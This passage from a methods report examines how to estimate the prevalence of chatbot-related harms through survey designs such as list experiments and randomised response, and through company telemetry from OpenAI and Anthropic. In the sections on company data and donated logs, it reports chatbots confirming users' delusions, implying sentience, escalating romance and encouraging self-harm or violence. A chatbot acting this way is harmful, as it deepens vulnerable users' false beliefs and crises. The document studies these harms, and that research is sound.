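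The strict definition also leaves out some people whom a chatbot harmed. It excludes someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who had never been psychotic, because the disorder counts as a risk factor, even if they would have stayed well without the chatbot. So the figure of 1 in 100,000 estimates how many people became psychotic without any warning sign that a friend knew of and chose to mention, not how many people chatbots have made psychotic.

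### What a better study would collect

A better study would start with a probability sample, in which every adult in the population has a known chance of selection. At a rate of 1 in 8,000, a sample of about 5,000 adults with 150 close ties each would produce enough reports to keep sampling error to around 20%. Extra money would be better spent on reducing the other errors.

The researchers would define a tie so that it holds in both directions, and estimate how many ties each respondent has by asking how many people they know in each of roughly 20 groups of known size. They would also define a case by things a friend could see, such as a fixed false belief that the person discussed with a chatbot and that led to lost work, a broken relationship or a hospital stay. Asking about "signs of AI psychosis" would leave too much to the respondent's judgment. Asking when the episode began would separate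 new cases from old ones.

At least one of the known groups should resemble AI psychosis. One option is people admitted to hospital with psychosis in the past year, since admissions are rare, sudden and often kept secret. Hospital records could provide the number of people admitted, and respondents could say how many such people they know. If the survey estimated that number accurately, this would be much stronger evidence that it can measure AI psychosis than an accurate estimate of the number of people named Michael. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of three, researchers would at least know how large an error to expect.

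To measure δ and τ, the researchers would also need people who had recovered from an episode to play the game of contacts. Even 50 players with ten contacts each would be enough to tell a τ of 0.3 from one of 0.7. The names on the cards should lead to ordinary acquaintances. Feehan and Salganik warn against asking drug injectors about drug counsellors, who are unusually likely to know about their drug use, and prefer groups such as postal workers. A study of psychosis should avoid asking about nurses for the same reason.

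Finding these players would be difficult. The Curitiba researchers paid drug users to recruit other drug users, which worked because they knew each other. Most people who have had chatbot delusions don't know others who have, so researchers would have to recruit through clinics and support groups. Acquaintances of patients and support-group members are probably more likely to know about the delusions than acquaintances of people who recovered quietly at home. The measured τ would then be too high and the final estimate too low, though still better than a guess.

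Precision is the hardest factor to measure, and Feehan and Salganik knew of no practical way to do it. It would require tracing and interviewing the people respondents report. Killworth and colleagues tried something similar and gave up because the logistics were too difficult. A study of AI psychosis could ask respondents to pass on an invitation to the person they reported, and have clinicians interview those who accept. Many would refuse, especially those who still see nothing wrong. A few dozen interviews would still give a first idea of whether η is nearer 0.2 or 0.9, a difference that alone changes the estimate by a factor of 4.5.

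## List experiments and other questions that hide the individual answer

In a list experiment, the researcher asks people only how many statements on a list are true of them. Someone who would not tell an interviewer about a romance with a chatbot might still be willing to give that number. Miller introduced the method in 1984 as the "item count technique", according to *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), and others have since used it to study racial prejudice, drug use and vote buying.

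### From counts to an estimate

The researcher starts with a few harmless statements. For a survey about chatbots, they might be these, with invented figures for how many people each is true of:

| Statement | True for |
|---|---|
| I used a search engine in the past week | 90% |
| I have asked a chatbot to improve something I wrote | 50% |
| I own a smart speaker | 40% |
| I have built a computer from parts | 10% |

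A random half of the sample sees these four statements. The other half sees the same four and a fifth: "I have had a romantic conversation with a chatbot." Everyone reports how many statements are true for them, but not which ones, so researchers can't tell whether someone who answers "3" has had such a conversation.

The shares in the table add up to 1.9, so people with the short list will count 1.9 true statements on average. If people with the long list average 2.0, the extra 0.1 comes from the fifth statement, and about 10% of people have had a romantic conversation with a chatbot. Statisticians call this subtraction the difference-in-means estimator:

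estimated prevalence = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

The researcher doesn't need to know the shares in the table, because the random split makes them nearly the same in both halves.

Interviewers can also let respondents see that their individual answers are hidden. In *Nothing but the truth* (Lépine, Treibich and D'Exelle, 2020), women in Senegal and Burkina Faso held marbles behind their backs, moved one from the right hand to the left for each true statement, and then told the interviewer how many were in the left hand.

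### What has to be true

The subtraction relies on two assumptions, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out before applying the method to language models instead of people. One is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others. A statement about romance could make respondents suspicious enough to undercount the harmless statements too. Choosing harmless statements on a related subject helps the sensitive one stand out less.

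Researchers can partly test whether adding a statement to the list changes how people answer the others. If it doesn't, the extra statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. So if 30% of people with the short list answer "0" or "1" but 40% of people with the long list do, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, some people must have changed their other answers.

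The other assumption is that people count the sensitive statement truthfully. Li (2022) considers this a strong assumption that may fail in many list experiments, and developed a way to calculate upper and lower limits for the prevalence under a weaker one. Bell and Bishai (2021), in *Can you repeat the question?*, looked for signs of hesitation in a survey of 6,035 women in Rajasthan, India. Each woman answered one list that included having had an abortion and one that did not. Compared with the other women, those who reported an abortion when asked directly spent about five seconds more on the list that included it, relative to the list that did not. They may have been working out what their number would reveal. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 10 seconds.

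A count at either end of the scale also reveals the individual answer. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal the romance by truthfully answering "5", so they may say "4" instead. This ceiling effect lowers the estimate. A floor effect can occur when "0" is the embarrassing answer, for example if the sensitive statement is about always using condoms. The sample list includes one very common statement and one rare one so that few people have a count of 0 or 5.

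In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) let students with the long list of seven statements choose "0 or 7" as a single answer, so that neither extreme revealed a student's individual answers. Newton counted all of these answers as 0, because 34 students with the short list had answered 0 and only one had answered 6.

### Why a rare harm needs millions of respondents

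The variance of a group's average is the variance of the individual counts divided by the size of the group. Because the two groups are independent, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances:

standard error = √(variance of long-list counts ÷ n₁ + variance of short-list counts ÷ n₂)

For lists like the one above, the variance of the counts might be about 0.8 in each group. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is √(0.0008 + 0.0008), which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. An estimate of 10% would have a 95% interval from about 2% to 18%.

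To measure a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%, a list experiment would need a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, and even then the confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 0.2%. That standard error is an eightieth of the 4 points for groups of 1,000, so the researcher would need 80² = 6,400 times as many people, or 6.4 million in each group. The total of 12.8 million is about one in 20 American adults. A direct question would give the same standard error with about 4,000 people.

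The difference is so large because almost everyone answers "no" to a direct question about a rare harm, so the answers vary less as the harm becomes rarer. In a list experiment, nearly all the variance comes from the harmless statements, so it stays about the same however rare the harm is.

Researchers can reduce the variance by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person. If exactly one of two statements were true for everybody, that pair would add nothing to the variance. But variation in the number of true harmless statements also protects respondents. If that number were two for everyone, an answer of "3" would reveal that the sensitive statement was true of the respondent.

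A double-list experiment gets more information from each person. Everyone answers two different lists, with the sensitive statement in the first list for half of them and in the second for the other half. The researcher then averages the two estimates. Lépine and colleagues found that this cut the standard error by about 40%, which is as good as nearly tripling the sample. The two lists also gave matching estimates, which is a useful check. Estimating a harm with a prevalence of 0.1% would still require about 4.6 million people.

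### Wartime sexual violence in Bosnia

A list experiment about a fairly rare harm shows how little the method can reveal at an ordinary sample size. For *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Schaub, Greiner-Filsinger and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,059 adults in person, nearly 30 years after the war. Half said how many of three things had happened to them: having to leave home, being part of a prisoner exchange and seeing someone killed. The other half's list also included "I was subjected to sexual violence". Another pair of lists covered family members. Interviewers also gave respondents a tablet to answer direct questions in private.

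| Person harmed | Direct question (95% interval) | List experiment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 1.61% (0.71 to 3.60) | 2.40% (−5.42 to 10.22) |
| A family member | 6.02% (3.85 to 9.30) | 9.57% (3.04 to 16.09) |

The interval for personal exposure extends below zero because the subtraction can give a negative result, even though a prevalence cannot be negative. The estimate's standard error is about 4 points, the same as in the example with 1,000 people per group.

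Schaub and colleagues conclude that the list experiments independently confirm the direct answers. The family estimate gives this some support, but the personal estimate gives almost none. Its interval includes both zero and a rate six times the direct estimate, so the two methods would have appeared to agree even if five in six victims had hidden what happened to them. Sexual violence in that war was also more than ten times as common as a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

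### Voter fraud and alien abduction

Careless answers are a separate problem that a larger sample does not solve. In *Alien Abduction and Voter Impersonation in the 2012 US General Election*, Ahlquist, Mayer and Jackman (2014) used a list experiment to estimate how many people had voted in someone else's name, and found no evidence that this was widespread. However, 12 people, about 2.5% of those given the long list, claimed that all five items were true of them. If true, their answers would mean that Americans had cast at least five million fraudulent votes.

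Most people who claimed the maximum seemed to be rushing through the survey. To find out whether they were answering carelessly, the researchers surveyed another 3,000 people in 2013 and included a list with an item about abduction by extraterrestrials. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, reports that 36 people, or 2.4% of those who saw the abduction item, claimed all five items on the list. Each was therefore claiming to have been abducted by aliens, served on a jury, had a tax audit, had a flight cancelled and received telemarketing calls in the same year. About a quarter of these people also claimed everything on the voter fraud list.

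The difference in means was close to zero for both voter impersonation and alien abduction. For texting while driving, a common behaviour that the researchers added as another check, it was in line with the rates of about 27% to 31% found in earlier surveys. A more complex statistical model gave high rates of both impersonation and abduction, because it treats anyone who claims every item as truthful. The difference in means did much better, but Ahlquist and colleagues acknowledged that their survey could not distinguish a rate of zero from other low rates.

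### How careless counting creates cases

Careless answers can also inflate the estimate from simple subtraction. Suppose some respondents pick a number at random. With four statements, they pick a number from 0 to 4, which averages 2. With five, they pick from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5. The difference is 0.5, as if half of these people had the sensitive trait.

If 1% of the sample answers at random, the estimate for a very rare harm rises by about half a percentage point, which is five times a true prevalence of 0.1%. If that 1% always chooses the highest number available, the estimate rises by a full point. The estimate falls if some people give the same low number whichever list they see, because they add nothing to the difference between the two lists' average answers, and any real cases among them go uncounted.

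Random answers to a direct yes-or-no question would also add half a point, but follow-up questions to people who said "yes" can remove some of those. A list experiment can't use such follow-ups because respondents don't say "yes" to any individual item.

Some people also misunderstand the task. In Newton's pilot survey, an attention check listed six statements, of which only the fifth could be true. The right answer was "1", because the question asked for a count, but many students entered "5", the true statement's number. Newton reworded the instructions and labelled the statements with letters instead of numbers.

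One remedy is to add to the short list a statement that is false for everyone. Both lists then have the same length, so random answers cancel out. Researchers can also use trap questions to screen out careless respondents, although Pew Research Center (2026) found that these only somewhat improved the quality of opt-in polls.

### When concealment is worth the noise

List experiments have worked well for some common behaviours that people hide. Among 1,700 women in Burkina Faso, Lépine and colleagues' list estimates of partner violence were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than the direct answers. Among 500 sex workers in Senegal, their list estimate of condom use was 17 points lower than the direct answers. The lower figure is plausible because nearly all sex workers in Senegal tell interviewers that they use condoms, yet their infection rates are high.

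List experiments have had mixed success overall. Zaal and colleagues reviewed studies from 2017 to 2021 and counted 29 list experiments. Fifteen (52%) reduced the bias from people giving socially acceptable answers, eight had mixed or unclear results, and six did not reduce it. The review also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Li and Van den Noortgate, which combined 246 effect sizes and favoured list experiments over direct questions.

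Most such studies count a method as successful if more people admit to something embarrassing. Zaal and colleagues warn that this "more is better" assumption is unreliable for list experiments. Careless counting also raises the estimate, so a list experiment can appear to succeed because respondents miscounted.

Even when a list encourages honesty, the gain has to outweigh the extra noise. According to Zaal and colleagues, Blair and colleagues estimated that list designs produce about 14 times as much noise as direct questions, so researchers need a large sample, a large expected bias or both to justify using a list. By the earlier arithmetic, a list experiment with 2,000 people in total has a standard error of about 4 points. It will usually come closer to the truth than a direct question only if concealment lowers the direct figure by more than about 4 points.

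If a harm has a prevalence of 0.1%, concealment can lower the survey estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Guessing zero without running a survey would almost always be closer to the truth than the estimate from a list experiment with 2,000 people. A list experiment would need more than three million people to be more accurate, on average, than a guess of zero.

### List experiments on AI use

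Researchers have tried list experiments on AI use that people might be reluctant to admit. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, asked Vietnamese students about cheating with AI. According to Newton, 9.6% admitted it when asked directly, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%.

Newton found a similar gap among British undergraduates: 8.9% admitted to cheating with AI when asked directly, while the lists gave an estimate of 21.9%. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 35%. The two questions also differed, because students asked directly could say that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% did so. Students with the list had to decide whether the statement about cheating was true. If all the unsure students had counted it as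 true, the list estimate would have been about 18% even if nobody had hidden anything.

The most informative test is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 people who take paid studies on Prolific to estimate how many had ever used AI to help complete one. Of the 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said yes (interval 8.7% to 14.3%). A double-list experiment with the other 1,996 gave an estimate of 14.2% (interval 9.7% to 18.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The list experiment's interval was 1.6 times as wide, even though it had four times as many respondents.

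Sehgal and colleagues also had chat histories and Prolific records donated by a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, 68.4% of whom had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the survey's respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study and no other respondents had, the figure for the whole sample would be about 43%, or three times the list estimate.

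Part of that gap may come from errors in classifying the chat logs. An automatic classifier checked an average of about 31 submissions per donor, and one false positive was enough to count a donor as having used AI. The donors were also selected for their experience on Prolific, so they had had more chances to use AI. Forgetting probably matters too. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions, and someone who used it once two years ago may not remember. Others may not think that a quick query counts as help. Hiding individual answers doesn't correct for forgetting or for different ideas of what counts as help.

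### Cards and birthdays

Other methods use chance to hide each answer. In randomised response, the respondent uses a card or die, for example, to decide how to answer. Zaal and colleagues describe a version in which people draw a card and keep it secret. They must say "yes" if it is a 1 or 2, say "no" if it is a 3 or 4, and tell the truth otherwise.

Suppose the deck has equal numbers of ten different cards: 1 to 7 and three face cards. Then 20% of people say "yes" because of their card, and 60% answer truthfully:

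share saying "yes" = 0.2 + 0.6 × prevalence

prevalence = (share saying "yes" − 0.2) ÷ 0.6

If 26% of people say "yes", the estimated prevalence is (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ 0.6, or 10%. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a real answer to the question or the result of drawing a 2.

Innocent people must sometimes say "yes" to something shameful, and some refuse. If a tenth of those who draw a 1 or 2 say "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls by 2 points and the estimate by 3.3 points, which would make the estimate for a rare harm negative. Zaal and colleagues report that John and colleagues found such refusals in experiments designed to test when the method fails.

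The crosswise model avoids forced answers. The respondent reads two statements, such as "I have had a romantic conversation with a chatbot" and "My mother's birthday is in January, February or March". They then say only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. About a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, so if p is the prevalence of romantic conversations:

share saying "same" = 0.25 × p + 0.75 × (1 − p)

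p = (0.75 − share saying "same") ÷ 0.5

If 70% say "same", p is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%.

Careless respondents can easily distort this design's estimates. People who click at random say "same" half the time, and the formula treats them as a group in which 50% have had a romantic conversation. If 10% of the sample clicks at random and nobody has had such a conversation, the estimate will be 5%.

Zaal and colleagues warn that researchers using the most common design of this type cannot tell greater honesty from random answers, and cite work by Höglinger and Jann as evidence of false positives. Their review covers nine experiments with such designs. Six produced more admissions than a direct question, but only two compared the results with a known true rate.

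The sample sizes needed also show how much precision each method gives up. The list figures in this table assume the same variance as before, and the other figures assume that everyone follows the instructions:

| Method | People needed for a behaviour at 10% (standard error of 1 point) | People needed for a harm at 0.1% (standard error of 0.05 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 900 | 4,000 |
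| Randomised response with cards | 5,300 | 1.8 million |
| Crosswise model | 8,400 | 3.0 million |
| Double-list experiment | 11,500 | 4.6 million |
| Single-list experiment | 32,000 | 12.8 million |

### Embarrassing companions and unnoticed delusions

These methods suit behaviour that is fairly common and that people know about but are ashamed to admit. Romantic use of chatbots may qualify, since many young adults hide it even from their partners. Suppose 5% of a group admit to it when asked directly but the true share is 15%. A double-list experiment with 5,000 people would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would almost certainly detect the gap, but it would probably miss the gap if the true share were 7%.

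*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* proposes making better use of such a sample by also asking everyone directly, then using the list to estimate hidden cases among those who say "no". If 5% say "yes" when asked whether they have had a romantic conversation with a chatbot, and the list suggests that 10% of the others have had one too, the combined estimate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. This assumes that every direct "yes" is true, which is reasonable for an embarrassing habit but not for a very rare harm.

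Suicidal crises might be common enough to measure this way among psychiatric patients, but not in the general public. Researchers would not know which patients were in danger, so they would need to tell all of them where to get help. Schaub and colleagues gave all their respondents a sheet with helplines and a psychologist's number.

None of these methods would help much with delusions. Delusions are too rare in the general population, and hiding the answers, like promising anonymity, makes no difference to people who don't know they are deluded.

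For dependence, simpler measures are worth trying first. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, used an anonymous online questionnaire to reduce embarrassment. Forgiving wording is another simple option. Researchers might begin a question by noting that many people find it hard to stop talking to a chatbot, and offer "only when I was lonely" as an answer alongside "yes" and "no". Zaal and colleagues found that forgiving wording worked in all 18 experiments that tested it, although 12 came from a single paper. Researchers would still have to decide whether someone who answers "only when I was lonely" counts as a case of dependence.

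## Counting from chat logs and company data

Chatbot companies can look for these harms in the conversations they already hold, without surveying anyone. They also have so many users that sampling error is small. For example, if a company checks a million users and flags 0.07% of them, the margin is only about 0.005 percentage points either way. False positives are still a problem, but they come from the software that flags users rather than from survey respondents.

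### From conversations to a percentage

Telemetry is data that a company collects on its own users' activity. To get a rate of harm from it, the company samples conversations from a fixed period, such as a week, and writes a taxonomy, a detailed guide to what counts as a sign of each harm. People can't read millions of conversations, so a classifier (usually a language model with the taxonomy in its instructions) flags the messages or conversations that seem to fit. People then read some of the flagged text to see how often the classifier is right. Finally, the company divides the number of flags by the number of messages, conversations or users.

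The choice of unit in that last step can change the result greatly. Suppose a woman has ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, sends 20 messages in each, and writes in one message that she wants to die. That is 0.5% of her messages and 10% of her conversations, and in a count of users she is one person at risk.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post that accompanied an update to ChatGPT's default model:

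| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of possible planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts without any plan. Some users showed signs of more than one problem, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

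Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied OpenAI's percentages to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. It also dropped some of OpenAI's hedging, reporting that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent" when OpenAI had written of indicators of potential planning or intent.

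OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis may leave out many of the people newspapers write about. OpenAI's taxonomy includes less severe signs, such as isolated delusions, but the figure covers only possible emergencies. A man who calmly believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new law of physics might not be counted.

OpenAI's post does not give the classifier's precision or recall, the number of conversations sampled, or the number of flagged messages needed to count a user. It also does not say how many of the people flagged one week were flagged again the next, which matters for turning a weekly rate into a yearly one. OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be comparable. A drop from 0.07% to 0.05% could mean that fewer people were in crisis or that OpenAI had tightened its definition.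 Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations would show which.

OpenAI reports in the post that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. The new model's score of 92% also measures its replies, on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. Neither number measures how accurately the classifier identifies users who are psychotic or suicidal.

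### How many of the flags are right

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives in order to detect a useful share of the real cases.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is a real case, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Out of a million users, 100 are real cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 users. The company would report that 0.11% of users show signs of the harm, but only about 8% of the flagged users would be real cases.

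OpenAI's classifier must do better than that on psychosis and mania, because it flagged only 0.07% of users in total. Even if every flag were wrong, its specificity would be 99.93%. That still leaves a wide range of possible true rates, since the true rate is the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by recall:

| Precision | Recall | True share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
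|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.008% | 62,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.04% | 310,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.21% | 1.7 million |

The second and third rows have the same precision, so the company could not tell them apart by reading flagged conversations alone. It would also have to find out how many cases the classifier missed.

Precision is fairly easy to measure. If clinicians read 500 randomly chosen flags, they can estimate it to within about 4 percentage points, although they may disagree about what counts as a case. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example of a million users, the classifier misses ten cases among nearly 999,000 unflagged people. Clinicians who read everything that 10,000 of those people wrote would have only about a 10% chance of finding a missed case. It is better to have the classifier score each conversation and have clinicians read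 many of those that scored just below the cutoff, where most missed cases are likely to be.

Errors also accumulate when a company counts users based on flagged messages. If a user sends 100 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, that user has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. This is higher than OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. Users who send the most messages are also the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

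OpenAI's two psychosis figures, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users, give some evidence against purely random errors. If the average user sends 28 messages a week and the flagged messages were scattered at random, about 0.28% of users would have at least one. The actual share was 0.07%, so each flagged user had about four flagged messages on average. This assumes that one flagged message is enough to count a user. Errors could also cluster in the same people, for example if a novelist spent a week writing dialogue for a paranoid character.

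Precision also depends on whose messages the classifier reads. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people harmed by chatbots, their classifier flagged 81 messages as suicidal. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69, or 85%. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133, or 62%. If about half of the 391,562 messages in the logs came from users, the 12 mistakes about suicide amount to about one in 16,000 user messages. At that rate, the classifier would each week wrongly flag about 0.17% of people who send 28 messages a week, slightly more than OpenAI's entire figure for suicidal planning. The error rate should be lower in the general public, because most people's conversations probably give a classifier less to misread. But real cases would also be much rarer, so precision could easily be far below 85%.

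### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published much more about its methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which someone comes to hold false beliefs, or makes judgments or takes actions that don't reflect their own values.

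A small model first removed conversations that were very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7% of the total. A larger model then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measured the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The other four covered vulnerability, attachment, dependence and treating the chatbot as an authority.

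The model rated 0.076% of conversations, or fewer than one in 1,000, as having severe potential for distorting beliefs. It rated about one in 300 as showing severe vulnerability. Vulnerability describes the user's situation, such as a suicidal crisis or an abusive home, and Claude may have played no part in it.

A conversation can also have "potential" for harm without the user being harmed. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and could abuse that power but usually doesn't. A conversation gets the severe rating for beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented information, but the user may have held the delusion for years or may not believe the invented information. In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated ordinary events as proof that the user was being stalked, with replies such as "CONFIRMED"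 and "SMOKING GUN". These replies are alarming, but they don't establish what happened to the user.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found these signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They say these figures are probably a lower bound, because users may never realise they were misled or may not return to tell the chatbot. Those are good reasons to expect missed cases, but the figures are a lower bound only if there are few false positives, and the researchers had checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of real examples. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce a rate of 0.05%.

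The researchers checked the main ratings more thoroughly. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and these 350 ratings matched the model's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The researchers included many severe conversations because 50 chosen at random would probably have contained none.

The 96% offers limited reassurance about the headline figure, which depends on the line between two neighbouring levels, moderate and severe. The study's closer analysis covered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, of which only about 1,140 can have been severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten of the moderate conversations as severe, about 600 conversations in the severe group would be errors, more than half the total. The check also used a single human rater, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

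Errors in the first stage, by contrast, lower the estimate. The researchers ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down. The cheap screening model would have thrown out about 12% of those rated moderate or severe. The share lost from the main sample may have been different, because the model passed 22% of the 5,000 conversations but only 7% of the main sample, which suggests the two sets were quite different.

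One scale was meant to find users who treat the chatbot as their superior, for instance by calling it "Master", but it also mistakenly picked up users who did the reverse. Making the chatbot call *them* "Master" was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in that analysis. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such errors and warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

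They also found that users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints to find these cases would therefore miss many of them, for the same reason that surveys do.

### Conversations are not people

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, partly for privacy, so they could not tell how many people were involved. Suppose that 10,000 people have 100,000 conversations in a week, of which 76 are severe:

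| How the severe conversations are spread | People affected | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 76 people have one each | 76 | 0.76% |
| 19 people have four each | 19 | 0.19% |
| 2 people have 38 each | 2 | 0.02% |

All three rows have the same rate per conversation, 0.076%. A random sample of conversations also overrepresents heavy users, because someone with 100 conversations is 100 times as likely to appear in it as someone with one.

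Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Many of these conversations could involve the same people from one day to the next, so the estimate is not a count of new people each day.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar by coincidence and don't confirm each other. OpenAI counted users in a week and looked for signs of illness in them, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked mainly at whether the chatbot had validated something false.

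A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the product for. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was any safer. An app that people use only for companionship could have a far higher rate than Claude even if its conversations about relationships were no more dangerous.

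Counting messages also distorts estimates, because very long conversations have a large effect on any percentage of messages. The 4,761 conversations that Moore and colleagues studied had a median length of 14 messages but a mean of about 82, so a few very long conversations supplied most of the messages.

### Logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues instead studied people who were already known to have been harmed. They recruited some through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, which they advertised publicly and on a private social media site. Others came through the Human Line Project or from journalists. Because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, all 19 people in the study had delusional conversations, so the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence.

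The 19 chat logs are useful for showing what happens during a case. Nine involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Across all the logs, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic. It's impossible to tell which from the logs alone.

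When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases. (One passage in the paper gives 17%, probably by mistake, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.) These percentages come from 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages, sent by people who were selected because things had gone badly. People whom a chatbot helped may never have entered the sample, so the failure rate among all users in crisis is probably lower.

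The study also has no comparison group. The researchers found signs of flattery or agreement in most of the chatbots' messages, but the same might be true of conversations with people who stayed well. Moore and colleagues accept that many of the behaviours they coded also occur in harmless conversations. To find out which are more common in delusional cases, researchers would need logs from unharmed people who used the same chatbots just as heavily.

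Researchers could estimate prevalence from donated chat logs if the donors came from a random sample of the population. Sehgal and colleagues' study of AI use on Prolific shows that hundreds of people will share their ChatGPT histories, although those donors were not a random sample. Researchers could also interview the donors to check whether they had identified cases correctly from the logs. People with the most to hide would probably be the least willing to take part, and measuring a harm that affects one person in 1,000 would require many thousands of donors.

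### What the logs leave out

Even a company's complete logs contain only what people typed. If a woman who is being stalked writes that her former husband is following her, a classifier may label this a persecutory delusion. A user who loses his job because of a delusion may never mention it to the chatbot. Moore and colleagues had few diagnoses or medical outcomes for their participants, though journalists had confirmed some of the events described.

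One person's delusion can also involve several products. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated answers from other chatbots as further proof of their cosmic importance, and others who planned how to move a beloved AI companion from one platform to another. Each company sees only part of such a case and may not recognise it. If two companies recognise it, adding their figures counts the same person twice.

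A company may have nothing to classify when users delete conversations or use a private mode, and the users most ashamed of what they write have the strongest reason to do so. A classifier can also miss messages from users who aren't trying to avoid it, for example when someone uses a euphemism for suicide.

Role-play causes both false positives and missed cases. Anthropic's system rated one group of conversations as showing moderate vulnerability, but they were long fictional stories about abuse, self-harm and suicidal characters. In most of them, there was no way to tell whether the user was also in distress. Moore and colleagues had to revise their classifier's instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements. Ignoring fiction altogether could miss real cases, because one of their participants began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot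 was a sentient version of one of the characters.

Finally, a weekly figure covers only people who used the product that week, so it leaves out those who have stopped because they were admitted to hospital, died or swore off chatbots. The worst cases may therefore be counted for only a few weeks, while people with milder attachments are counted for years.

### Figures on teenagers

OpenAI published further figures in an October 2026 report on teenagers, but those that reached the press measure use rather than harm. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. These figures are compatible with a serious problem among a few teenagers. If a harm affected one in 1,000, all of those affected could be among the heaviest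 2% of users, and their use would barely change the average.

OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenage users stopped or paused within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The company presented this as evidence that its measures work. Determining whether the reminder had any effect would require comparing this figure with the share of teenagers who stop within five minutes without a reminder.

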